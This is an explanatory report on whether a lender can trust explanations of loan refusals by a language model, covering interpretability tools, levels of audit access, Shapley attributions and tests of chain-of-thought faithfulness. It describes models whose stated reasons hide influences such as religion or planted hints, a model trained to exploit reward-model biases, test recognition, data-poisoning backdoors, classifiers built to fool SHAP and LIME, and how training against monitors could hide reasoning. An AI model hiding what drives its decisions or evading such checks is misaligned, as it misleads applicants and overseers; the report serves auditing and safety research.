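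The strength of each link in the graph is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The strengths of the links into a feature add up to its total input, just as the contributions in the scorecard add up to the gap between two applicants. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes the weak ones. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and accounts for four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph does. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, and researchers sort these into groups by hand.

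In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a replacement with 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A more direct link from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this route.

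Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state.

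Another experiment is closer to what an auditor of the lender's model might want. Anthropic had trained a version of the model to exploit known biases in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. When asked about law schools, it would list some and then suddenly urge the reader to call the emergency services or to vote. Features related to the biases were active in every conversation, even when no bias was relevant. When the researchers suppressed these features, the share of answers with the emergency advice fell from 42% to 6%, and the share with the voting advice fell from 56% to zero.

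The same model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. In the graph for this answer, the bias features contributed only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, contributed more, and training had apparently tied these directly to chocolate. Yet suppressing the bias features alone changed the answer to "vegetables". An intervention can thus change an answer even when it acts on a minor cause.

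The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so a search that finds nothing should reassure an auditor only slightly.

Two of the gaps would be especially awkward for the lender. The graphs do not explain how attention is determined, so they cannot show why the model attended to one line of a long application and not another. Each graph also covers only one token. If a model writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before its recommendation, a graph for "refuse" might show little more than the model repeating a conclusion it reached much earlier.

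### Turning internal activity into text

The newest tools translate activations into words without tracing the connections inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and used it on Claude models. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output number changes when one input number changes slightly. The researchers average the Jacobians from many token positions to get a fixed conversion from activations to words for each layer. For a given point in a text, the lens uses the activations there to list the words that the model is disposed to use, even if it never writes them.

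The lens picks out a collection of patterns that Anthropic calls the J-space. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space is a small part of the model's activity and emerged in training without anyone designing it. When a user asks Claude what it is thinking about, the reply names concepts in the J-space, and Claude is less able to report on the rest of its processing. Gurnee and colleagues also altered these patterns, and report finding reasoning and reactions that did not appear in the model's output.

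Anthropic's researchers compare the J-space to the part of human thought that people can put into words. Bergmann (2026) recounts in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that many readers took this as a claim that Claude is conscious. Their paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences, and the lender's case does not depend on the answer.

For the lender, the lens might show "gambling" as the model reads an application that never uses the word. That would give an investigator a lead that is missing from the written answer, without anyone having to guess it beforehand. The lens would not show which part of the application prompted the concept. The researchers also say that a much larger volume of automatic processing happens outside the J-space, and a refusal could depend on that processing.

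The readings also contain errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, largely discards the clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary.

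Other researchers train a separate language model to describe activations in full sentences. These descriptions can be far richer than a list of words, but the describing model is also opaque and could fluently describe something that is not in the activations. Researchers still have to test a description by changing the activations and checking that the original model responds as the description implies.

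Reading a model's internal activity could also help developers monitor it in use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques of all kinds as new, with poorly understood limits.

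### Is a complete explanation attainable?

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called developers' ignorance of how their own models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but thought that recent advances had made it possible to solve the problem before models became overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's target, as quoted by the reference site Longterm Wiki, was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a more modest goal than complete explanation, because developers could detect most harmful behaviour without being able to explain an ordinary refusal.

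*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the obstacles to explaining how a model works inside. Its contributors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so it largely reflects the field's own view. According to the paper, the methods need both conceptual and practical improvement. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, leave reconstruction errors, are expensive to train for large models, and describe a model's activations but not the mechanisms that produce them. Researchers also have to work out how to use the methods for specific purposes and address social and political questions about who uses them and for what.

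The DeepMind team had already questioned the goal itself, writing in its 2025 update that it was unclear whether a model contains any single set of "true concepts" to discover. By December of that year, the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as an aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recommends choosing a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only when those fail. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* includes Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested among the examples that influenced the speaker.

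Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also gives other reasons for the change. Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that only read text may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

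Two of the leading teams in the field dropped the same goal within about a year, so outsiders have reason not to expect anyone to reach it soon. This is weaker evidence that the goal is impossible, because urgent work can displace a promising long-term project as easily as a hopeless one, and the new results on neurons came out only weeks before Lindsey's update.

The more serious doubt is that a full explanation may be too large for anyone to understand. Lindsey and colleagues concluded in 2025 that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the mechanisms faithfully. If they are right, researchers might one day produce a complete and correct account that no person could follow, so it would not be simulatable in Lipton's sense. Any usable explanation would then have to leave things out, and its value would depend on what it left out.

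### What a refused applicant's lender would need

Suppose the lender persuades the developer to investigate why one application was refused. The explanation would be useful in the applicant's letter only if it addressed that specific application, identified causes and not just associations, covered the main factors, and could be checked by someone other than the developer.

Current methods can meet the first two conditions at least some of the time. The developer might run the J-lens on the application, find a pattern for "gambling", suppress it and see the probability of refusal fall from 70% to 40%. This would be a causal finding about a single case, and a scorecard with no field for gambling could not have produced it. But none of the experiments above involved a loan decision, so it is unknown how often such an investigation would succeed. The one-in-four figure for attribution graphs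 comes from prompts that researchers chose, on a smaller and older model.

Covering the main factors is much harder. The letter needs to give only the two or three factors that mattered most, not the whole computation. But to call gambling a main factor, the developer must know that nothing it overlooked mattered more, and no current method can establish that. An investigator could go wrong as in the soup example, where suppressing a weak cause was enough to reverse the answer. The size of an effect also depends on whether the developer replaces the removed pattern with zero, the average applicant's value or the value for someone who narrowly passed. The scorecard posed the same problem of choosing a comparison group, but here nobody has a complete list of factors to compare.

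The lender cannot check any of this itself, because every method in this section needs the model's activations, which a closed-weight model's API does not normally supply. Researchers can and do repeat such work on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released the code for their lens. An outsider can use these tools to learn whether a method tends to work, but not whether the developer applied it properly to the lender's model in this applicant's case.

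Some banks are developing their own methods. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interview two quantitative analysts at Barclays about a way to monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability. Few lenders have such specialists, and a loan officer could do little with a graph of several hundred nodes. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, argues that existing methods rarely connect understanding to action, and proposes a system in which experts in a field such as lending could question a model, receive explanations in their own terms and order corrections without knowing how the model works inside. The proposal is a research agenda with eight open questions, and lenders cannot yet buy such a system.

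## Would access to the weights solve the deployer's problem?

Access to the weights would solve only part of the lender's problem. An examiner who had them could find patterns that queries alone are likely to miss, and a lender that ran its own copy would know that the model had not changed. But even the developer, which has the weights, can't be confident that it has found the main reasons for a refusal, so the lender couldn't be either. The weights also wouldn't show how the developer had trained the model.

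### Five levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an examiner can see everything inside the model and train it further. There are many levels in between. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code and internal records. The table below applies a more detailed version of this scale to the loan example.

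| Access | What it adds | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The examiner can vary an input and compare the outputs | Send one application under two names and count the refusals |
| Queries with token probabilities | The examiner can see how close the model came to a different answer | Notice that a name moves "refuse" from 70% to 68% |
| Fine-tuning | The examiner can train the model further and see what behaviour emerges | Check whether the developer's training removed a bias or only hid it |
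| Full weights | The examiner can read and alter activations, and calculate which changes to an input would matter most | Suppress a pattern linked to nationality and compare the recommendations |
| Weights with training data and records | The examiner can look for the source of a behaviour and see what the developer has already tested | Find out whose judgements taught the model what a risky borrower looks like |

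Token probabilities mostly save effort. An examiner using sampled answers would need about 4,300 queries for each name before the two-point difference was twice the typical sampling error. An examiner with the probabilities needs only one query for each name. The saving is smaller if the model reasons before it answers, because each probability then applies to a single stretch of reasoning and the examiner has to average over many.

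Fine-tuning can reveal behavior that no ordinary query would. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored harmful abilities that developers had tried to remove. Those abilities included explaining how to commit crimes, so expecting fine-tuning to reveal a bias in lending is an extrapolation.

With the weights, an examiner can also calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each number in the model changed slightly. Gradients can guide a search for inputs that make the model fail, including strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to try.

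The weights may also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from queries. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An examiner limited to queries can collect answers that show no flattery, but the next answer might show some. If a probe could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. The lender's examiner could run the same test for nationality. A failed probe is not conclusive, though, because the information could be present in a form that the probe can't detect.

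Training data and records are useful even without the weights. For instance, if they show that the developer trained the model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, an examiner knows which biases to test for.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues were arguing against common practice. As far as the public knew in early 2024, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models consisted mainly of querying them. Google had told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

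Their main objection is that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the examiner picks. The lender's model might treat every name on a test list equally and still penalise letters written in imperfect English, which nobody tested. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. And an examiner who can only send queries may be unable to tell whether the model or the filters around it caused a strange reply.

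*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, which lets an examiner query the system, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This matters for the lender, whose applicants are subject to the whole system, including any hidden prompts and filters that someone studying only the weights would miss. But the results hold only for the version and inputs tested, and the paper also considers when an audit needs more than queries.

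Casper and colleagues seem right that examiners with more access will find more. How much more they find depends on their tools, and interpretability methods are still unreliable. For now, having the weights would mainly allow a better search for problems.

### Why full transparency still requires trust

Some developers, such as those of Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, publish the weights, the training data and the training pipeline (the code and settings that turned the data into the model). In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) ask whether users of such a model no longer need to trust its developer, as is largely the case for users of open-source software.

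Users can't confirm that a language model's published training data produced its published weights. With software, anyone can rebuild a program from its published code and check that the result matches the distributed version bit for bit. But retraining a frontier language model is too expensive for almost everyone, and the same data and code would not produce the same weights twice. The developer might have used another dataset without disclosing it.

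The data would not settle the matter even if the user could confirm the link. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In principle, somebody could train the lender's model to approve any application that contained a certain phrase. The data contains far too much text to inspect closely, and Zingg and colleagues cite a theoretical proof that some backdoors are undetectable even to a person with the weights. "Fully transparent" models are also often trained on text generated by less transparent models, and may pick up traits from them.

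Technical remedies exist but do not yet work for frontier models. In attested training, protected hardware signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. The user must then trust the hardware maker instead of the developer. So far, researchers have shown this method to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning. Another method, verifiable training, has worked on a model with a billion weights but requires the checker to do a lot of computation.

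These findings are compatible with the argument for white-box audits, because access can reveal problems even if it can't rule them out. If an examiner suppresses a pattern linked to nationality and the recommendations change, the examiner has found something worth investigating, whatever data the developer used. But if the examiner finds nothing, the lender still has to trust that the developer concealed nothing.

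The two papers also concern different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access under confidentiality rules, while many of the security risks that Zingg and colleagues describe come from publishing a model to everyone. Attackers can use the weights to design better attacks, and developers have no quick and reliable way to repair a model afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how much a clean result is worth. Casper and colleagues hope a thorough understanding of a model's computation will eventually support strong assurances, though they admit that scaling up such analysis is an unsolved problem. Zingg and colleagues think weights do not currently allow robust predictions of behaviour. Zingg and colleagues are closer to the truth for now, because today's interpretability tools miss so much.

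### Should the lender run an open-weight model?

The lender could get the weights without anyone's permission by switching to an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The version would stay fixed, and the lender could check its copy against the original by comparing hashes (short codes calculated from the files). Nobody could withdraw the model, whereas US export controls temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026.

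The lender could also log the full prompt, the reasoning text that closed APIs hide, and the token probabilities. If an applicant complained two years later, it could run the same application through the same model again. Specialists could study the model with probes and interventions. The lender would lose much of this if it rented an open-weight model from a hosting company. Most of the suspected silent changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* affected open-weight models that other companies hosted.

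Most open-weight models would give the lender only the weights. Zingg and colleagues list Llama 4, DeepSeek V4 and the Kimi K2 family among those whose training data and pipeline are closed. They also note that the EU AI Act sometimes reduces obligations for models with an open-source licence, which could mean these models get less scrutiny.

The lender would give up some capability. Earlier in 2026 the research group Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and described the gap in capability as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts the lag at 3.4 months for the best open model it tracked, down from nearly ten months around December 2024.

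Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones.

None of these figures measures accuracy on loan applications, and a few months' lag may matter little for a narrow, repetitive task. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for such repetitive automation. The lender can find out whether the lag matters by testing both kinds of model on its own past loans.

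Hosting is harder to judge in advance. A model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2, needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per weight, so the lender would have to buy or rent many AI chips and employ people to run them. It would also have to provide the safeguards that the developer of a closed model normally provides, such as filtering outputs and watching for misuse. For example, an applicant could hide instructions to the model in a letter, and published weights can make such attacks easier to design.

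For a bank with experienced engineers, an open-weight model looks like the better choice if it performs about as well on the bank's own loans. The records and the fixed version would be valuable even if nobody ran a probe. A small lender without such staff would gain much less. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a closed model may suit users with little technical expertise, who can't use the openness but still face the extra risk of attack.

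### Inspection by a trusted third party

A lender that keeps its closed-weight model could rely on an examiner who has better access. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors could run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. They would follow confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors.

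Anthropic has begun something like this. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions.

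METR's 2026 reviews have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk but criticised the arguments for them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions (those that conflict with what its developer intended) was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak, and its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could have known without special access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that the risk from AI automating research was very low. It originally judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

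Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report, in which Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Their best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

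A lender that reads a redacted report should therefore allow that the full version may be less reassuring. The public version still lets readers see what the conclusion depends on, though they cannot check the withheld evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims and lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

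A reviewer's statement about redactions helps readers decide how much to rely on the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely much more on METR's judgement.

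For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Access to this data did not remove the uncertainty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

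The terms of a review matter too. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. When a developer has a veto, a lender that sees only favourable reviews can't tell whether unfavourable ones were blocked. Reviewers who work from a developer's own report may also miss the problems that the developer missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse classifiers, which the company had not noticed earlier.

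All these reviews concern catastrophic risks, so the lender can learn almost nothing from them about whether the model treats loan applicants fairly. An examiner with similar access could investigate that by testing whether names or nationality affect recommendations and looking inside the model for the cause. The lender would also need to know that the API serves the model the examiner studied. Zingg and colleagues suggest that an outside party could confirm this through unannounced checks. Developers may not volunteer for such scrutiny, since Casper and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires it.

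## Can an explanation of a single output be trusted?

A lender has to check an explanation of a single output before relying on it. Without access to the model's weights, the lender can get two kinds of explanation. It can calculate how much each part of an application contributed to the recommendation, using only the model's inputs and outputs, or it can read an explanation that the model generates. The calculation takes a lot of computation and may not tell the applicant what to change. The generated explanation is easy to get but often leaves out factors that changed the recommendation.

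### Shapley values for a prompt

Shapley values can divide a recommendation among the parts of a prompt, much as they divide a credit score among its inputs. The lender splits the application into passages, such as the income line, the list of debts and each paragraph of the applicant's letter, and calculates how much each contributed to the recommendation. *TokenSHAP* (2024) does this with tokens or longer strings, scoring each partial prompt by how similar its reply is to the reply to the full prompt. The probability of "refuse" is a better score for a lender, because a reply approving the loan may share most of its wording with one refusing it.

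An exact calculation needs that probability for every combination of passages. Each passage is either included or left out, so n passages have 2ⁿ combinations, and 20 passages have 1,048,576. At one query a second, the calculation for a single applicant would take twelve days. This assumes that the API returns token probabilities and that the model does not reason before it answers. Otherwise the lender has to estimate each probability from repeated answers, and with 100 repeats the full calculation would take more than three years.

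Sampling makes the calculation practical. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) explained how three small open-weight models estimated the chance of repayment from 21 facts about a borrower. Their software averaged over four random orders of the facts instead of every possible order, and filled in the facts not yet revealed from five typical borrowers. This took about 440 model calls per applicant (4 orders × 22 stages × 5 borrowers), compared with about 2,205 for an older method.

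Four orders are a small sample, though. If a fact's contribution typically varies by 10 percentage points from one order to another, the average over four orders will typically be off by 5 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 100 orders, or 11,000 calls.

The lender must also decide what to replace a removed passage with. Values from other people can contradict the rest of the application, as they can with a credit model. If the lender deletes the income line instead, the language model may treat the gap as a warning sign and reject the application for a reason that never applied to the applicant.

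### Why correct values can still mislead

A Shapley value measures how much an input contributes to the gap between a model's output for one person and its average output, but it does not show how the output would change if the input changed. Suppose two models use credit utilisation as their only input, and both give an applicant a 70% chance of refusal, compared with an average of 40% for other people. The Shapley value of credit utilisation is 30 percentage points in both models. But if the applicant used a little less credit, the chance of refusal might fall to 55% in the first model and rise to 80% in the second.

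*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that this problem is general. The result covers methods, such as SHAP, that are linear and whose values add up to the whole gap between the model's output and a baseline. Linear means that the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. If the models are sufficiently flexible, as neural networks are, two of them can respond in opposite ways to a small change in an input and still receive the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution can only guess which model they have. The lender can avoid guessing by changing the input and querying the model again.

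*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a different limit, giving a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two equally accurate models use the same two correlated inputs, but one relies more on the account balance and the other on utilisation. A faithful ranking puts a different input first for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one must put one input ahead of the other. A lender that refits its own scorecard already faces this problem. A lender using a closed-weight model would face it mainly when the developer replaced the model.

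A model's owner can also manipulate these methods deliberately. SHAP and LIME work by testing a model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that detect these inputs. Such a classifier can decide real cases by race and artificial ones by a harmless factor, and the explanation then attributes the decision to the harmless factor. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to make both methods resist this attack. The developer of the lender's model has little reason to build in such an attack, but an application with half its passages missing also looks artificial, and a language model may treat it differently from a complete one even if nobody intended that.

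### Asking the model for its reasons

Most lenders would ask the model to explain its output. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested how well four small open-weight models could describe their own use of financial data in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They asked each model whether a given input would push its prediction up, down or neither way, and compared the answer with the direction shown by Shapley values. When the models also gave a brief rationale, average agreement ranged from 29% to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing.

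The researchers suspect that the models judged inputs by their names, so that "profit" sounded favourable regardless of how the model used the figure. The largest model had only nine billion weights, and the questions were about inputs in general, not particular decisions. A frontier model might do better on a specific application.

Applicants often want to know what would have changed the decision, and models answer this badly too. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. They then asked each model to change the facts so that its prediction would flip, and checked in a new conversation whether it did.

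When the models were asked only to change the prediction, nearly all their changes worked, but they were far too large. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. If the lender's model behaved similarly, many applicants who followed its advice exactly would be refused again.

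*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to related questions. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore carry information about how a model behaves. But an explanation could improve predictions by describing what the model usually does and still omit the factor that decided one applicant's case.

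### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers add a factor whose influence they can measure. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 40 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

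The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that study swayed models with cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and the models' explanations did not mention the cues. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Using six kinds of hint, it found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a loan officer shouldn't take detail as a sign of faithfulness.

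Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint. The share was only 36% when the model was told it had given the same answer before, and 79% when it was told the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

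These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The average rose from 70% to 83% when a second automatic judge scored the same answers. Even a rate of 100% would not mean that the explanations were complete, because the test checks for only one planted factor.

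### Hints that resemble a loan application

Information that might bias a loan decision is often implied. For example, a name or turn of phrase may suggest an applicant's nationality. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on such cues in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. The models answered questions on contested subjects after seeing evidence of the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. A judge checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences.

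For every model, this appeared in the reasoning less often when the preference was implied by raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. It also appeared less often when the evidence came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. A lender's system might well fetch bank statements through such a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

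*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested loan decisions using synthetic applications. In one experiment, two versions of each application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but when the decision changed, only 12% of its responses cited religion. In one pair, it cited the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when refusing one version, but said other strengths outweighed the same ratio when approving the other. A loan officer who read either response alone would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

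*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) reports results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers used only questions that each model could normally answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer in the data attached to each question. All eleven models chose that wrong answer more often with this simple hint than without it.

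The researchers then measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it gave that answer anyway. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, whose raw reasoning is hidden, the judge probably read summaries or reasoning in the visible reply. GPT-5.5's figure could therefore be high partly because a summary left out an acknowledgment of the hint.

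### When written reasoning is more reliable

The same experiment also supports using written reasoning to monitor models. In a harder version, the hint was a sum such as (X + D) mod 4, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the total is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C. A model that can't do this silently has to write out the steps, where a monitor can see them. With hints like these, unacknowledged use fell close to zero for most models and from 38 points to 5 for GPT-5.5.

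Emmons and colleagues found this effect in Google's Gemini models in 2025. They distinguished reasoning that a model needs to reach an answer from reasoning that only justifies an answer it has already reached. If a dangerous plan takes many steps to work out, some of it should appear in the model's written reasoning. This is a good argument for monitoring, but how well it holds depends on the model. Opus 4.8, for instance, could multiply large numbers almost as accurately without writing out the steps. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually wrote out steps they could have skipped, but warn that training a model against a monitor could end this habit. They also couldn't tell whether models ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out or were less willing to follow them once they had to reason openly.

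The argument for monitoring a model's reasoning gives little support for trusting the reasons it states for refusing a loan. A model can mark down an applicant for an unfamiliar name without a long calculation, so its reasoning may not mention the name. A monitor that checks thousands of outputs is also useful if it catches many of the harmful plans and misses some, but a refusal letter has to name the main factors for one particular applicant. That applicant gains nothing if the model's explanations are right for most other people.

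### Summaries in place of reasoning

A lender that uses a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic gets at most a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each reply so that a conversation can continue, but the customer can't read it. The company says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they may leave out a passing remark about an applicant's nationality. OpenAI may require an organisation to complete verification before it can use summaries with the latest models.

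In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight model through one common kind of API to return the raw reasoning by default.

Without the reasoning, the lender has only the answer, which is much less informative. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, drawn from 12 open-weight models. In 55% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 12%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time.

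### Checking the reasons for one refusal

The lender can check a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to and asking again. Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant, and its explanation lists a high debt-to-income ratio and a short credit history. The lender first sends the original application many times, because the same input can produce different outputs and explanations (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Each query needs a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence it.

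Next, the lender changes one fact and everything that depends on it. A lower debt, for example, must also appear in the monthly payments and in the applicant's letter. The model version, settings and system prompt stay the same, including the request for reasons, because asking for an explanation can itself affect a model's predictions. It is also worth changing something that the model did not mention. Here are invented results from 200 queries for each version:

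| Version of the application | Recommendations to refuse |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| Debt-to-income ratio cut from 45% to 25% | 66% |
| Credit history extended from one year to eight | 31% |
| Both changes | 12% |
| Original facts, with the letter rewritten in fluent English | 48% |

With 200 queries per version, the typical sampling error in the difference between two of these refusal rates is a little under 5 points. The credit history clearly matters. The debt ratio also matters when the credit history is longer, since changing it then lowers refusals from 31% to 12%. Changing the debt ratio alone lowers refusals by only 4 points, which could be sampling error.

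The applicant's English also appears to matter, although it was not in the model's explanation. Before concluding this, the lender should check that the rewriting didn't change anything else, such as the letter's tone or how clearly it explained a missed payment.

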